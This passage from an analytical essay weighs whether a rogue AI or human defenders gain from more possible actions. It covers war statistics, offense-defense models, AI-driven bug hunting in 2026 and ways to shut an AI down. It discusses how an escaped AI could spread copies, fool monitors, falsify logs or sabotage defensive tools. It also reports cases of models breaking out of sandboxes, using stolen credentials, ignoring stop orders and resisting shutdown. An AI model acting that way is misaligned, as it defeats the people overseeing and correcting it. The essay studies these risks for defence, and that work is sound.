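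The 63.6% is also based on only 22 wars with opposite approaches, listed in the article's appendix. The weaker side won 14 of them. If those 22 wars were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. Some of the 14 may have been stalemates or unfinished wars, which count as losses for the stronger side. Another 27 wars are unclassified because the records don't show how the sides fought.

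Some of the classifications are also doubtful. Vietnam appears as an opposite-approach war in a footnote but as a same-approach war in the appendix. Moving it would barely change the percentage. A more serious problem for the theory is that the appendix also lists the Algerian war of independence and the Soviet war in Afghanistan as same-approach wars. Under the theory, the stronger side should win such wars, but it famously failed in both.

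### Did the strategy cause the victories?

The LessWrong post points out that if underdogs win 63.6% of the time when they fight the right way, being weaker is an advantage, and a strong country should get rid of most of its army. Being weaker can't be an advantage in a zero-sum game, because a strong country could leave most of its army at home and fight as the weak one does. One commenter replies that the figure compares underdogs that chose their strategy well with stronger sides that didn't, so the stronger side should change its strategy and keep its army.

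Other commenters suspect that the underdogs in the study were not typical. They may have tried something unconventional only when they had a promising plan, and backed down otherwise. Suppose guerrilla warfare wins 60% of the time in countries with mountains or thick forest, and 10% of the time in open country. If only the countries with good cover try it, the recorded success rate will be 60%, but a country of open plains that tried it would still lose 90% of the time.

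The data may also leave out failed revolts that historians remember as rebellions rather than wars, though this seems less serious because the appendix includes many revolts that failed. The study also covers only conflicts that killed an average of at least 1,000 people a year in battle, so it excludes weak sides that gave in at once or whose leaders the police arrested before they could begin.

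The same problem would affect any record of attempts by AI systems to take control. A capable system might act only when it had found a promising plan. The attempts people saw would then succeed more often than such attempts in general.

Unfamiliarity may also explain some of the victories. The post describes a hypothetical game with strategies numbered 1 to 99, in which higher numbers usually win but take longer to learn. Strategy 5 happens to beat everything in the 90s. A beginner who plays it can defeat several masters, but starts losing once the masters switch to strategy 89.

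Armies can't switch so easily. Arreguín-Toft notes that they equip and train for the enemy they consider most dangerous, and that the US army in Vietnam had prepared for a land war in Europe. *Managing asymmetric conflict* (Dunne, Garcia-Alonso and colleagues, 2006) applies a similar idea to governments facing guerrillas and dominant firms facing new competitors. In its model, challengers with few resources can win because they move second and attack in ways that the incumbent's past investments don't cover. New fronts therefore help the weaker side most when its opponent is slow to adapt.

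### Which side would be the underdog?

A newly escaped AI would have far fewer resources than humanity, so it would gain from new fronts as any underdog does. It could divide its efforts among hacking, fraud and persuasion, and avoid whatever people guard well. This advantage doesn't depend on intelligence, since a small band of human criminals has it too. An AI's success at opening many fronts would therefore be, on its own, weak evidence for the widening claim.

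The Blotto game also counts against part of the claim that a wider range of actions arms the defenders. Early on, humanity is less skilled but has far more resources, and the side with more resources gains nothing from having more places to fight. It does better by closing fronts, for example by disconnecting equipment that doesn't need to be online. But the options people usually have in mind, such as cutting the power to a data center, remove an opponent's forces from all the battlefields at once rather than adding new ones, and the Blotto game has no such move.

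If the AI later controlled most of the world's computers, factories and weapons, humanity would be the weaker side. People would then gain from new fronts, and the AI would have to protect power lines, mines and chip factories all over the world. The Blotto results apply equally to this case because they depend only on the sizes of the two forces.

The results from real wars are harder to apply to an escaped AI. Most of the weaker sides in Arreguín-Toft's study were defending territory they lived in, whereas an escaped AI with few resources would be the attacker. The weaker sides that won also usually did so by outlasting the enemy's patience. According to Arreguín-Toft, US forces had defeated North Vietnam militarily by 1969, but the United States still withdrew four years later because the American public had turned against the war. An AI has no public to turn against a war, so human resistance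 could wear it down only by destroying things it needed or by convincing it that victory wasn't worth the losses.

Guerrillas also depend on the stronger side's restraint, because they leave their farms and families where the enemy can reach them. Arreguín-Toft expects guerrillas to lose to an opponent without restraint, since it can destroy the population that feeds and hides them. A hostile AI might have no restraint. The AI would also have the advantage early in a conflict, when humanity is the stronger side, because voters might not put up with months of blackouts and closed networks, while the AI could wait.

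### Resources are a source of options

More resources also give a side more options. Suppose there are 20 possible actions and each takes the same amount of resources. A side with enough resources for two actions can choose from 211 combinations, including doing nothing, while a side with enough for ten can choose from 616,666. Most of the extra combinations may be useless, but the side with more resources can still do everything the other side can.

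The LessWrong commenter who compared acting in the world to forecasting the weather argues that nobody can predict the results of an action exactly, so even a brilliant plan is practical only if it still works when something goes wrong. More resources let a side correct its mistakes, which makes more plans practical.

Enough spare resources can make up for a large difference in skill. In the model of long tasks that Fogelson and colleagues describe, making a tenth as many mistakes raises a ten-step plan's chance of success from 35% to 90%. A side can get the same improvement without any extra skill if it has the resources to retry each failed step once.

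Early in a conflict, humanity would benefit from being better able to recover from mistakes. A government that raided the wrong data center could raid another the next day, but an AI with a few rented servers might not survive its first serious mistake, because a failed attempt could reveal what it was doing. It would have to choose plans that were unlikely to fail or whose failure nobody would notice.

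Turning resources into options also takes time. Arreguín-Toft points out that North Vietnam could change its strategy faster than the United States because it had two forces ready, one trained for pitched battles and the other for guerrilla warfare. The United States was far richer but had mostly trained for pitched battles. Humanity's wealth would likewise help little in a sudden crisis if nobody had trained emergency teams or decided who was in charge.

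Spare resources also help much less when the same problem can defeat every attempt. If a government's emergency teams all received their orders through a network the AI controlled, a second team would fail for the same reason as the first. An AI whose copies all ran at one cloud company would have a similar weakness, since the company could shut them all down at once.

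## Home advantage, and the test case of computer security

Besides its resources, humanity would have home advantage, which a defender gets from already occupying, knowing and running the world where the contest takes place. People built the data centers, know where the switches are and can rebuild things before anyone attacks them. Home advantage has five parts, which change in different ways as the range of possible actions grows and as AI takes over more work.

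| Part of home advantage | With a larger action space | With AI doing more of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the physical setting | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| Knowledge of one's own systems | Shrinks | Could go either way |
| Power to change them before an attack | Grows | Grows, if people can keep up |
| Numbers | Stay the same | Shrink |
| The challenger's dependence on what the defender runs | Shrinks somewhat | Shrinks a lot |

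Whoever controls the physical setting decides who gets through which door. A locked server room protects very well against someone who can only walk in, but much less well against someone who can also come in over the network or talk a guard into helping. If AI systems run the locks and cameras, an intruder can also get in by taking over those systems.

Defenders know their own systems because they have the blueprints, the passwords and the records of past repairs. But every added device or program is one more thing to know, and nobody understands the whole of a modern power grid. AI could help by reading code that people have never had time to read, but people who let AI write and maintain their systems will know less about them.

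Unlike chess players, who can't rearrange the board before a game, defenders can change a system before it is attacked. The more actions are possible, the more changes they can make, and AI speeds up the search for useful ones. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. An attacker with the same model could have found the same flaws, but only Mozilla could fix them for all Firefox users.

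New actions don't change how many people there are, but AI makes having more people less of an advantage, because anyone with enough computers can run thousands of copies of a program. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that cyberattacks have rarely had broad and lasting effects, mainly because attackers couldn't assemble enough experts. AI agents would remove that shortage. Having more people still helps with physical work, at least until there are enough robots to do it.

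Finally, a rogue AI would need electricity, chips and repairs from an economy that people run. A wider range of actions would give it more ways to get them, such as renting computers through a front company, but it would still need them. If AI systems come to run the power stations and chip factories, much of the home advantage could pass to the AI.

### One opening and one alarm

The usual reply is that an attacker needs only one opening, while a defender has to close them all. Suppose a defender runs 1,000 systems, each with a 99.9% chance of holding. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, and with 2,000 systems it rises to 86%. A larger action space therefore helps the attacker even if the defender guards each system as well as before.

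The same arithmetic that helps an attacker find one opening works against it once it is inside, because breaking into one computer rarely achieves much by itself. If taking over a power grid takes 20 steps, and the defenders have a 10% chance of noticing each one, the attacker finishes unnoticed only 12% of the time. The defenders need to notice only one step, provided they can still act when they do.

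Both calculations assume that the chances are independent. A flaw shared by all 1,000 systems would make them fail together, and an attacker that had switched off the alarms could take as many steps as it liked.

### How the balance changes with effort

Which of these effects is stronger may depend on how much both sides invest. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) model a conflict with a function F(A, D), which gives the attacker's expected success when the attacker invests A and the defender invests D. They ask how F changes when A and D grow in proportion.

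Their first example is an invasion. In one version, the front has ten points, and each side can usefully fight with at most one unit of troops at each point. The attacker needs twice the defender's force at a point to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. If each side has 1 unit, the attacker can send its whole force against a tenth of a unit, and 0.8 units get through. With 2 or 3 units each, 1.2 get through. With 4 units each, 0.8 get through, and with 5, none do, because the defender then has half a unit at every point and the attacker can't use more than one unit against it.

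The second example is software. A zero-day is a flaw that an attacker has found and the defender has not. Suppose a system contains N flaws, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average until a side has found them all. The expected number of zero-days is then

min(N, A) · (N − min(N, D)) / N.

If there are ten flaws and each side finds two, the attacker ends up with 1.6 zero-days on average. That average rises to 2.5 if each side finds five, falls back to 1.6 if each finds eight, and reaches zero if both find all ten. More effort on both sides helps the attacker at first, because the two sides rarely find the same flaws, but later helps the defender, because the defender has missed few flaws.

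This also limits how much an attacker can gain from extra skill. If the defender has found only two of the ten flaws, an attacker that finds all ten instead of two goes from 1.6 zero-days to 8. If the defender has found eight, even an attacker that finds all ten has only 2.

But a larger action space adds flaws. If new software raises the number of flaws from 10 to 40 and each side still finds eight, the attacker's expected number of zero-days rises from 1.6 to 6.4. So defenders have to search faster than the number of possible attacks grows, not just work harder than they used to.

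Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together guarantee this pattern:

- A defender that fully covers a point of attack stops nearly all attacks there.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- With less investment, it leaves gaps that the attacker can use.
- The attack as a whole succeeds if any part of it does, and fails if every part fails.

Missile defense probably fails the second condition. If each defending missile has an 80% chance of stopping its target, and each side fires ten, two get through on average. If each side fires a hundred, 20 get through. A wall of interceptors with no gaps would prevent this, but the interceptors would get in one another's way. So the attacker gains when both sides fire more missiles. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks that trick people, such as fraudulent emails, to later work. It is hard to see what it would mean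 to fully cover every person in an organization.

The software model's measure is also the number of zero-days, but an attacker may need only one. If a system has 1,000 flaws and each side finds 99% of them, the attacker still has about ten zero-days. Even if each side finds 99.9%, the attacker has one on average. So the later stage, in which effort helps the defender, may bring little safety until the defender has found almost every flaw.

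### Finding flaws and fixing them

Computer security in 2026 is a good test of this model because AI has given attackers and defenders much the same new ability to find flaws. In April, Anthropic gave selected organizations access to a new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, so they could search important software for flaws before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The program, Project Glasswing, aimed to give defenders "a durable advantage".

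The discoveries show that the software contained far more flaws than its owners knew about. They don't show who gained from the new ability, since attackers can use each flaw until someone fixes it. They may also be weaker evidence of Mythos's abilities than they seem. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

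Fixing has been slow. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) shows that the company had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects by November 2 and knew of fixes for 629, or about one in eight. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower rate, counting 217 fixes for 37,966 findings.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains most of the difference. The 217 are the findings that Anthropic's ledger marks as fixed, while the 629 include every finding for which a project has published a fix, whether or not the fix was a response to the report. Most of the 37,966 had never reached the projects. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, so it has some interest in a dramatic story. Neither figure includes what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed quietly in their own products, so Glasswing was probably more useful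 than the public record suggests.

Many of the reports also weren't worth fixing. VulnCheck found that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor flaws and not yet assessed the other nine. In a comparison that Cornelißen cites, Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as critical or high-severity, but maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Anthropic reports that 94.2% of the findings reviewed by outside security firms were genuine, but those firms had reviewed only about 17% of the findings, and Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step". Cornelißen's much smaller project checks every finding before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it has reported.

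Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the defender fixes every flaw it finds. If it fixes only a share f of them in time, the expected number of unfixed flaws the attacker has found becomes A(1 − fD/N), as long as neither side has run out of flaws to find. The table gives the results for a system with ten flaws.

| Flaws each side finds | All fixed in time | Half fixed in time | One in eight fixed in time |
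|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 0 | 5.0 | 8.8 |

If defenders fix no more than half of the flaws they find, more effort on both sides always helps the attacker. The long-run share of reported flaws that get fixed is probably higher than one in eight, because projects had only recently received many of the reports. But better tools for finding flaws won't solve a shortage of people who can check and repair them.

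Garfinkel and Dafoe found that overlap between the two sides' discoveries favors the defender, who then fixes more of the flaws that the attacker finds. AI seems to be increasing this overlap. By VulnCheck's count, Anthropic's ledger listed two duplicate findings in early September 2026 and 1,670 in early November. But overlap helps only a defender who fixes flaws quickly. If a known flaw stays open for months, overlap means that an attacker has probably found it too.

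Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives this as a reason for publishing flaws sooner. From January 2027, the company will give software makers 30 days instead of 90 before it makes a serious flaw public. The 90-day period was based on the assumption that others were unlikely to find the same flaw in the meantime. Anthropic will agree on a separate schedule for systems that can't meet the new deadline, such as critical infrastructure that is hard to update.

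Organizations that control their own software have done much better. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026 alone, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports a similar effort inside Anthropic. These figures suggest that the power to change one's own systems helps defenders a great deal when one organization can find a flaw, approve a repair and install it. They don't show how many flaws remain, how serious the fixed ones were, or how many of Microsoft's customers installed the updates.

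### More flaws, and more attacks

New entries in the public catalog of software flaws roughly doubled in 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for the year by November 13. A rival count had reached 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to AI. The count measures how much people have searched and reported, so it would rise just as fast even if the software were getting safer.

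VulnCheck estimates that attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws. Because the total has doubled, the same share now means about 1,400 exploited flaws instead of about 670. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports that Google similarly found the number of exploitations had almost doubled.

So attackers are using more flaws than before, and defenders are also closing more. Neither figure measures how much damage the attacks did, which would better show who gained, and both leave out attacks that nobody noticed.

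By July 2026, attackers had exploited about 1% of the flaws that AI is known to have found. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) quotes a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was so far helping research more than attacks. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited two of the 442 cataloged flaws credited to Anthropic, compared with about six at the average rate. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that people have exaggerated the danger, but it may equally be a sign that it works to report flaws to defenders first. The flaws credited to AI are also mostly those that defenders found, because attackers don't announce what they find with AI.

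Attackers have also had trouble with AI. Peterson (2026) describes reviewing thousands of published samples of attack code in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*. Fake samples written by AI have become common, and samples were most often rejected because they contained no attack code. But capable attackers are unlikely to publish their best work, so this is mainly evidence about amateurs.

### The PHP2Shell emergency

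In October 2026, defenders had to respond to two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. The flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, affected much of the internet at once and could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Security researchers had found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

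News of the flaw leaked before the fix was ready. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects reports from October 21, the day the fix was released, that some owners had taken their websites offline to wait for it. Others switched off file uploads as a stopgap, although one of PHP's developers warned that only the update would really help. Taking a website offline requires no understanding of the flaw and works against an attacker of any skill, as the arming claim would predict. But nobody can use the website while it is offline. A shop can tolerate that for an afternoon, but a hospital might not be able to tolerate it at all.

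Amazon recorded an attempted attack on October 17, four days before the fixes were released. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) adds that mass activity began soon after the release. Attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw, and many servers were still running outdated versions of PHP.

Reports disagree about how much harm the attack did. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes a limited problem. The attack "ravages servers", according to the headline of Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*. The defenders, PHP's small team of maintainers, had known about the underlying bug for two years and could have fixed it, but had not.

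A month after the repair, Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, reported another flaw that allowed the same kind of attack. An attacker could use it if something interrupted the server while it was overwriting a visitor's stored data. KataGo's developers had the same trouble with ring attacks, because blocking one variant left others open.

The emergency shows that people around the world can respond to a shared danger within days, mostly without anyone in command. It is weaker evidence about defending against a rogue AI. Criminals usually want money, and they gain little from attacking a website that its owner has taken offline. But if thousands of organizations shut down their own services, that might help an AI that aimed to cause disruption.

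### Defenders with AI of their own

In the main example, humanity faces an AI more skilled than people, but people would have other AI systems to help them, as Mozilla did with Firefox. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), Barak and Edelman argued that the contest to consider is between an AI with long-term goals and humans who use AI with short-term goals. People can judge the result of a short-term goal, such as a program or a bridge design, on its own merits, while a long-term goal, such as running a company for a decade, takes years to judge.

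Barak and Edelman argue that losing control would require powerful AI systems with long-term goals that are also much more useful than short-term systems in several key domains. They doubt that long-term systems would have this advantage because, like Hoel, they think the world is too chaotic to predict far ahead. They cite Swedish army entrance tests, on which the heads of large companies scored 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors scored 1.2 above. If raw reasoning ability were the key to long-term strategy, they argue, companies would choose much cleverer leaders.

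The test scores support the essay's argument only weakly, because companies choose leaders for many other qualities, and we can infer little from differences among Swedish men about a system far outside the human range. One reader objects that an AI would need a large advantage in only one long-term domain. The essay's footnote about chess also counts against its argument. Teams of a human and an engine used to beat engines alone, but no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the human no longer added anything.

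Their practical proposals don't depend on the claim about leadership, though. Humans with short-term AI could write far more software that is mathematically proven to meet its specification, which would rule out whole classes of attack. They could also use AI to monitor other AI systems and to make computers harder to break into.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, applies the idea to "AI 2027", a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one of its endings, an AI kills nearly everyone in 2030 with biological weapons. Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers in the story while everybody else's defenses hardly improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors and air filters in people's buildings.

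He estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate detection of infections by 3, and stronger immune systems by 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18, enough to stop even measles from spreading. These are rough guesses, and an engineered disease could be worse than measles. But even an imperfect defense might deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose, if an attack had a good chance of partly failing.

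Buterin expects defenders to eventually win in computer security because a developer with good AI tools can find a program's flaws before releasing it. This is the later stage of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, with the important improvement that nobody has to update millions of machines to remove a flaw that was fixed before release. Old software would still need repairing, and PHP2Shell shows how long that can take. To counter persuasion, Buterin proposes giving each person an AI that checks messages for them.

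Buterin's argument holds only if local authorities run physical security and are not all controlled by the leading AI, if the AI cannot break every country's defenses at once, and if it does not control information so completely that nobody tries to defend themselves. The first condition is the physical part of home advantage, and governments could lose it by buying all their security systems from one company.

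### Weaker, slower or disloyal tools

Kokotajlo grants that another capable AI could in principle defeat any particular attack. But in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), he worries that even a six-month lead may be too much, because the stronger AI could sabotage the defending AI's countermeasures or think of a strategy it missed. Tom Davidson, another researcher, replies there that six months seems tolerable because building things in the physical world takes years.

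How much a lead matters depends partly on how AI improves. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin said that if every system grows exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between the leader and the rest stays the same. If growth speeds up, the ratio widens, and a sudden breakthrough could put one system too far ahead for the others to catch up. A lead also matters less where defenders can fix nearly every flaw, since a perfect attacker can't use a flaw that no longer exists. But even a small lead could be decisive in attacks that no defender can recognize.

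Defenses may also come too late. In the same discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky asks why, if defensive AI is supposed to stay ahead, nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged. The slow repairs in 2026 support his point, because many of the flaws stayed open even though the tools existed. Delay affects attackers too, but they can wait until they are ready, while defenders usually don't know when an attack will come.

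The most serious objection is that the defenders' tools may be untrustworthy. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, argues in the replies to Kokotajlo that in "AI 2027" all the best AI systems belong to one coalition, so the defensive technology would come from the attackers. Those systems could fail to develop whatever would stop them, or develop a poor version of it. Having more companies build AI might not help much if they all trained their systems with similar methods and data.

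Davidson proposes that a company ask its AI for the 50 most promising defenses and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the AI had left out an excellent idea, that would be evidence that it was holding back, and the company could train it not to. Kokotajlo doubts that the evidence would persuade enough people, since an AI with somewhat different priorities looks much like an AI that is sabotaging the work. The test also can't reveal an omission that the human experts share.

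Defenders already have to take precautions with their tools. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that a newer version of Mythos is better at finding flaws and less prone to break out of the closed environments in which Anthropic tests it. But it can still break out, and it is risky for a program that people use to inspect critical software to act on its own.

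In security work, people can at least check much of what a tool produces. They can run the code that is supposed to demonstrate a flaw and test whether a repair stops it. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, thinks that a superintelligent AI could defeat such checks by exploiting errors in the checking software or in human judgment. Flaws that a tool deliberately leaves out are harder to catch, but different models increasingly find the same flaws, so a company could run several models and look for flaws that one of them never reports. This works only if the models aren't all hiding the same flaws.

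## Shutdown and physical destruction

Cutting a computer's power stops whatever is running on it, even if no one can trust the software. Shutdown is therefore the most obvious defense against an AI that might turn its opponents' own tools against them. It also fits the strongest game-theoretic case for the claim that a wider range of actions arms the defenders, because everything a rogue AI could do requires running hardware. But the defenders have to reach all of that hardware and be able to tolerate the consequences of shutting it down.

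### Stopping a program on a known machine

Shutdown works well on a small scale. Fortune (2026) reports that Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make sure AI agents behave, saw her own agent start deleting her emails in bulk. It ignored her repeated orders to stop, so she shut it down. She was watching at the time, knew where the agent was running, and lost little by stopping it.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) reports that some AI systems have resisted shutdown in tests. Companies are working on shutdown controls that would be harder for an agent to evade. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, 2026) describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, one agent or a company's entire account. It then blocks the credentials (passwords and access keys) the agent needs to act.

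OpenAI changed its emergency procedures after an incident in July 2026. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* that OpenAI's models broke out of a closed test environment and used stolen credentials to get into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI startup. A second AI now monitors the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

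A day is plenty of time to stop a program if monitoring detects the problem. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 specially designed simulated attacks over ten trials. According to Axios, the monitoring never caught 20 of them, always caught eight, and caught the other 12 only some of the time. Developers already have the means to stop an AI that is still on their own computers, so the weak point is detection.

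People might also hesitate to shut down an AI. *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* compares the decision to the OpenAI board's attempt to fire Sam Altman, who was back in charge within days. The comparison is loose because Altman had loyal employees and investors, but an AI that millions of people relied on for their work would also have defenders, even if it never asked for their support.

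### Cutting power to a data center

If nobody can stop the program, people can try to shut down or destroy the building where it runs. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) arranges the possible responses as a ladder with six rungs, each of which can fail in a different way.

| Response | Why it might fail |
|---|---|
| Monitor the AI | It hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
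| Disconnect it voluntarily and revoke its credentials | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Copies are running on other people's hardware |
| Shut down the data center | The operator refuses, can't be reached or is compromised |
| Force network companies to cut the connection | They miss one of the many paths |
| Disconnect the electricity grid | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers abroad |

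Colgan and colleagues think that cutting the power would be most useful in an emergency of moderate severity. In their example, a firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial hacking and runs it as an agent on rented computers. Over several weeks, the agent gains access to a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and feeds the firm false logs. The model's developer can't shut the agent down because the developer doesn't control the firm's version. Nobody can revoke all the agent's credentials because no complete list exists. But the agent still runs on identifiable hardware, so somebody could in principle go to the computers and turn them off.

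Cutting a data center off from the grid may not be enough to shut it down. In two recent events, data centers that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. If the utility blacked out a whole district, homes could lose power while the AI kept running. It would be much better for the operator to switch off the machines from inside. An outsider would need to disable both the grid connection and the backup supply, and it is unclear who could lawfully order this.

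Defenders can also have trouble finding the building that houses a rogue AI. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could host the AI are smaller, less visible and more numerous than those that could have trained it.

These problems could easily occur together, because a capable AI might cause all of them. It could persuade the developer that nothing is wrong, falsify the monitoring and compromise the system that carries out shutdown orders. Multiplying the probabilities of the failures as if they were independent would therefore underestimate the risk to the defenders.

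### How copying defeats local shutdown

All of this assumes the AI is in one place. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centers, and that a rogue AI trying to avoid shutdown would quickly copy itself to any servers it could reach. Colgan and colleagues accept that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if an agent can move faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

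A single surviving copy of the AI could start spreading again, so people would need to stop it at every site. Suppose they have a 95% chance of stopping it at each site, and the outcomes are independent. Their chance of stopping it everywhere is 95% if it has one site, 60% if it has ten, and only 0.6% if it has a hundred.

A partial shutdown could still weaken the AI enormously. If it had 100,000 copies running in three large data centers and 50 on scattered machines, closing the data centers would remove 99.95% of its copies. For this reason, Gruetzemacher distinguishes containment, which takes away the AI's freedom to act, from neutralization, which removes the threat. A contained AI might leave dormant copies on many kinds of devices. If people restored the power and the networks before finding those copies, they could face the same threat again.

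Containment therefore gives people time, and its value depends on what they can do with that time. They would have to search a very large number of machines, possibly without the networks they normally use to inspect them.

### Three options against a global AI

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research institute RAND, considers a case in which local measures are no longer enough because an AI has spread around the world, or is about to, and threatens human survival or the continuity of the US government. The paper assesses three responses the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice: nuclear explosions in space, an internet shutdown, and software that fights the AI.

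Vermeer assumes that the AI can survive without human maintenance. This leaves out the AI's dependence on people, which is part of humanity's home advantage. The paper's pessimistic results therefore apply more to a late stage of a conflict than to the first days after an escape.

#### Nuclear explosions in space

A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse, which induces high voltages in wires below, and longer wires pick up more. The field peaks at about 50,000 volts per meter, so a one-centimeter antenna picks up 500 volts, possibly enough to destroy the small components attached to it.

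Buildings weaken the effect considerably. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field to a tenth, so the same antenna would pick up only about 50 volts. Large computing facilities may be especially well shielded, and many modern electronics have some protection against static discharge. The damage also depends on which way the wires run and whether the equipment is switched on. Vermeer thinks nobody can know the real effect without setting off a pulse.

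The area of strong effect is also fairly small. A warhead generally has to explode below 100 kilometers to produce the peak field on the ground. Its pulse can then reach more than a million square kilometers, but the field exceeds three-quarters of its peak over only about 100,000, an area roughly the size of Iceland. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 detonations. Earth has about 150 million square kilometers of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

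15,000,000 / 100,000 = 150 detonations.

They couldn't all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs time to recover between pulses, and nobody knows how long.

People would need far fewer warheads if they knew which data centers to target, but Vermeer points out that cutting the power to those data centers would then probably be the better option. People would be most tempted to use the pulse when nobody knows where the AI is, which is also when they would need the most warheads.

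Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate. Even without retaliation, the electromagnetic pulse could wreck the power grid, whose long lines are very vulnerable to it, without damaging computers inside shielded buildings. Losing the grid would harm the AI too, but it might recover using backups or shielded robots. People would lose the electricity, communications and computers they needed to keep fighting it. Vermeer considers it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for a successful attack would hold.

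#### Shutting down the internet

The purpose of an internet shutdown would be to stop the AI from spreading and from coordinating its copies. Even a perfect one would leave the existing copies running, so people would still have to find and remove them.

The first method uses routing. The internet consists of about 200,000 separately run networks, which use the border gateway protocol to announce to one another which addresses they can reach. If all the largest providers withdrew these announcements, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. However, the US government would need to control nearly all those providers at once, and most are probably based abroad. Monitoring systems would detect such a large change and might reverse it automatically. A capable AI might also set up its own routes through smaller networks.

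A newer security system would make central control easier, because five regional registries can vouch for routing announcements. Anyone who controlled their cryptographic keys could forge or invalidate routes. But few networks use the system. In an unrepresentative survey that Vermeer cites, only 15% of participants had even reviewed or tested it.

The second method targets the domain name system, which translates human-readable names into numerical addresses. Twelve organizations run the 13 root name servers at the top of this system. Nine of the organizations are headquartered in the United States and the other three in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so this may be the easiest shutdown for the US government to arrange. The shutdown would have to cover nearly 2,000 copies of the servers around the world. Many other servers keep local records, so most ordinary lookups would keep working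 for about a day.

The third method is physical disconnection. Networks meet at more than 1,000 exchange points, and there are more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. But traffic is so concentrated that disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchange points and certain groups of cables would probably disrupt a large majority of it. According to a 2016 estimate, 50% to 70% of all internet traffic passed through data centers in Loudoun County, Virginia.

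That would still leave satellites, links within countries and private cables in place. A more complete shutdown would require thousands of people at hundreds of sites to act together, which Vermeer judges infeasible unless someone first rebuilds the infrastructure to allow quick disconnection.

A slower network would hinder copying much more than coordination. Suppose an AI's files total one terabyte. Sending them takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but more than nine days at 10 megabits per second. A page of instructions would still arrive in a fraction of a second at the slower speed. Partial disconnection could therefore be valuable before an AI had spread, but far less useful once copies were in place.

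#### Programs that fight the AI

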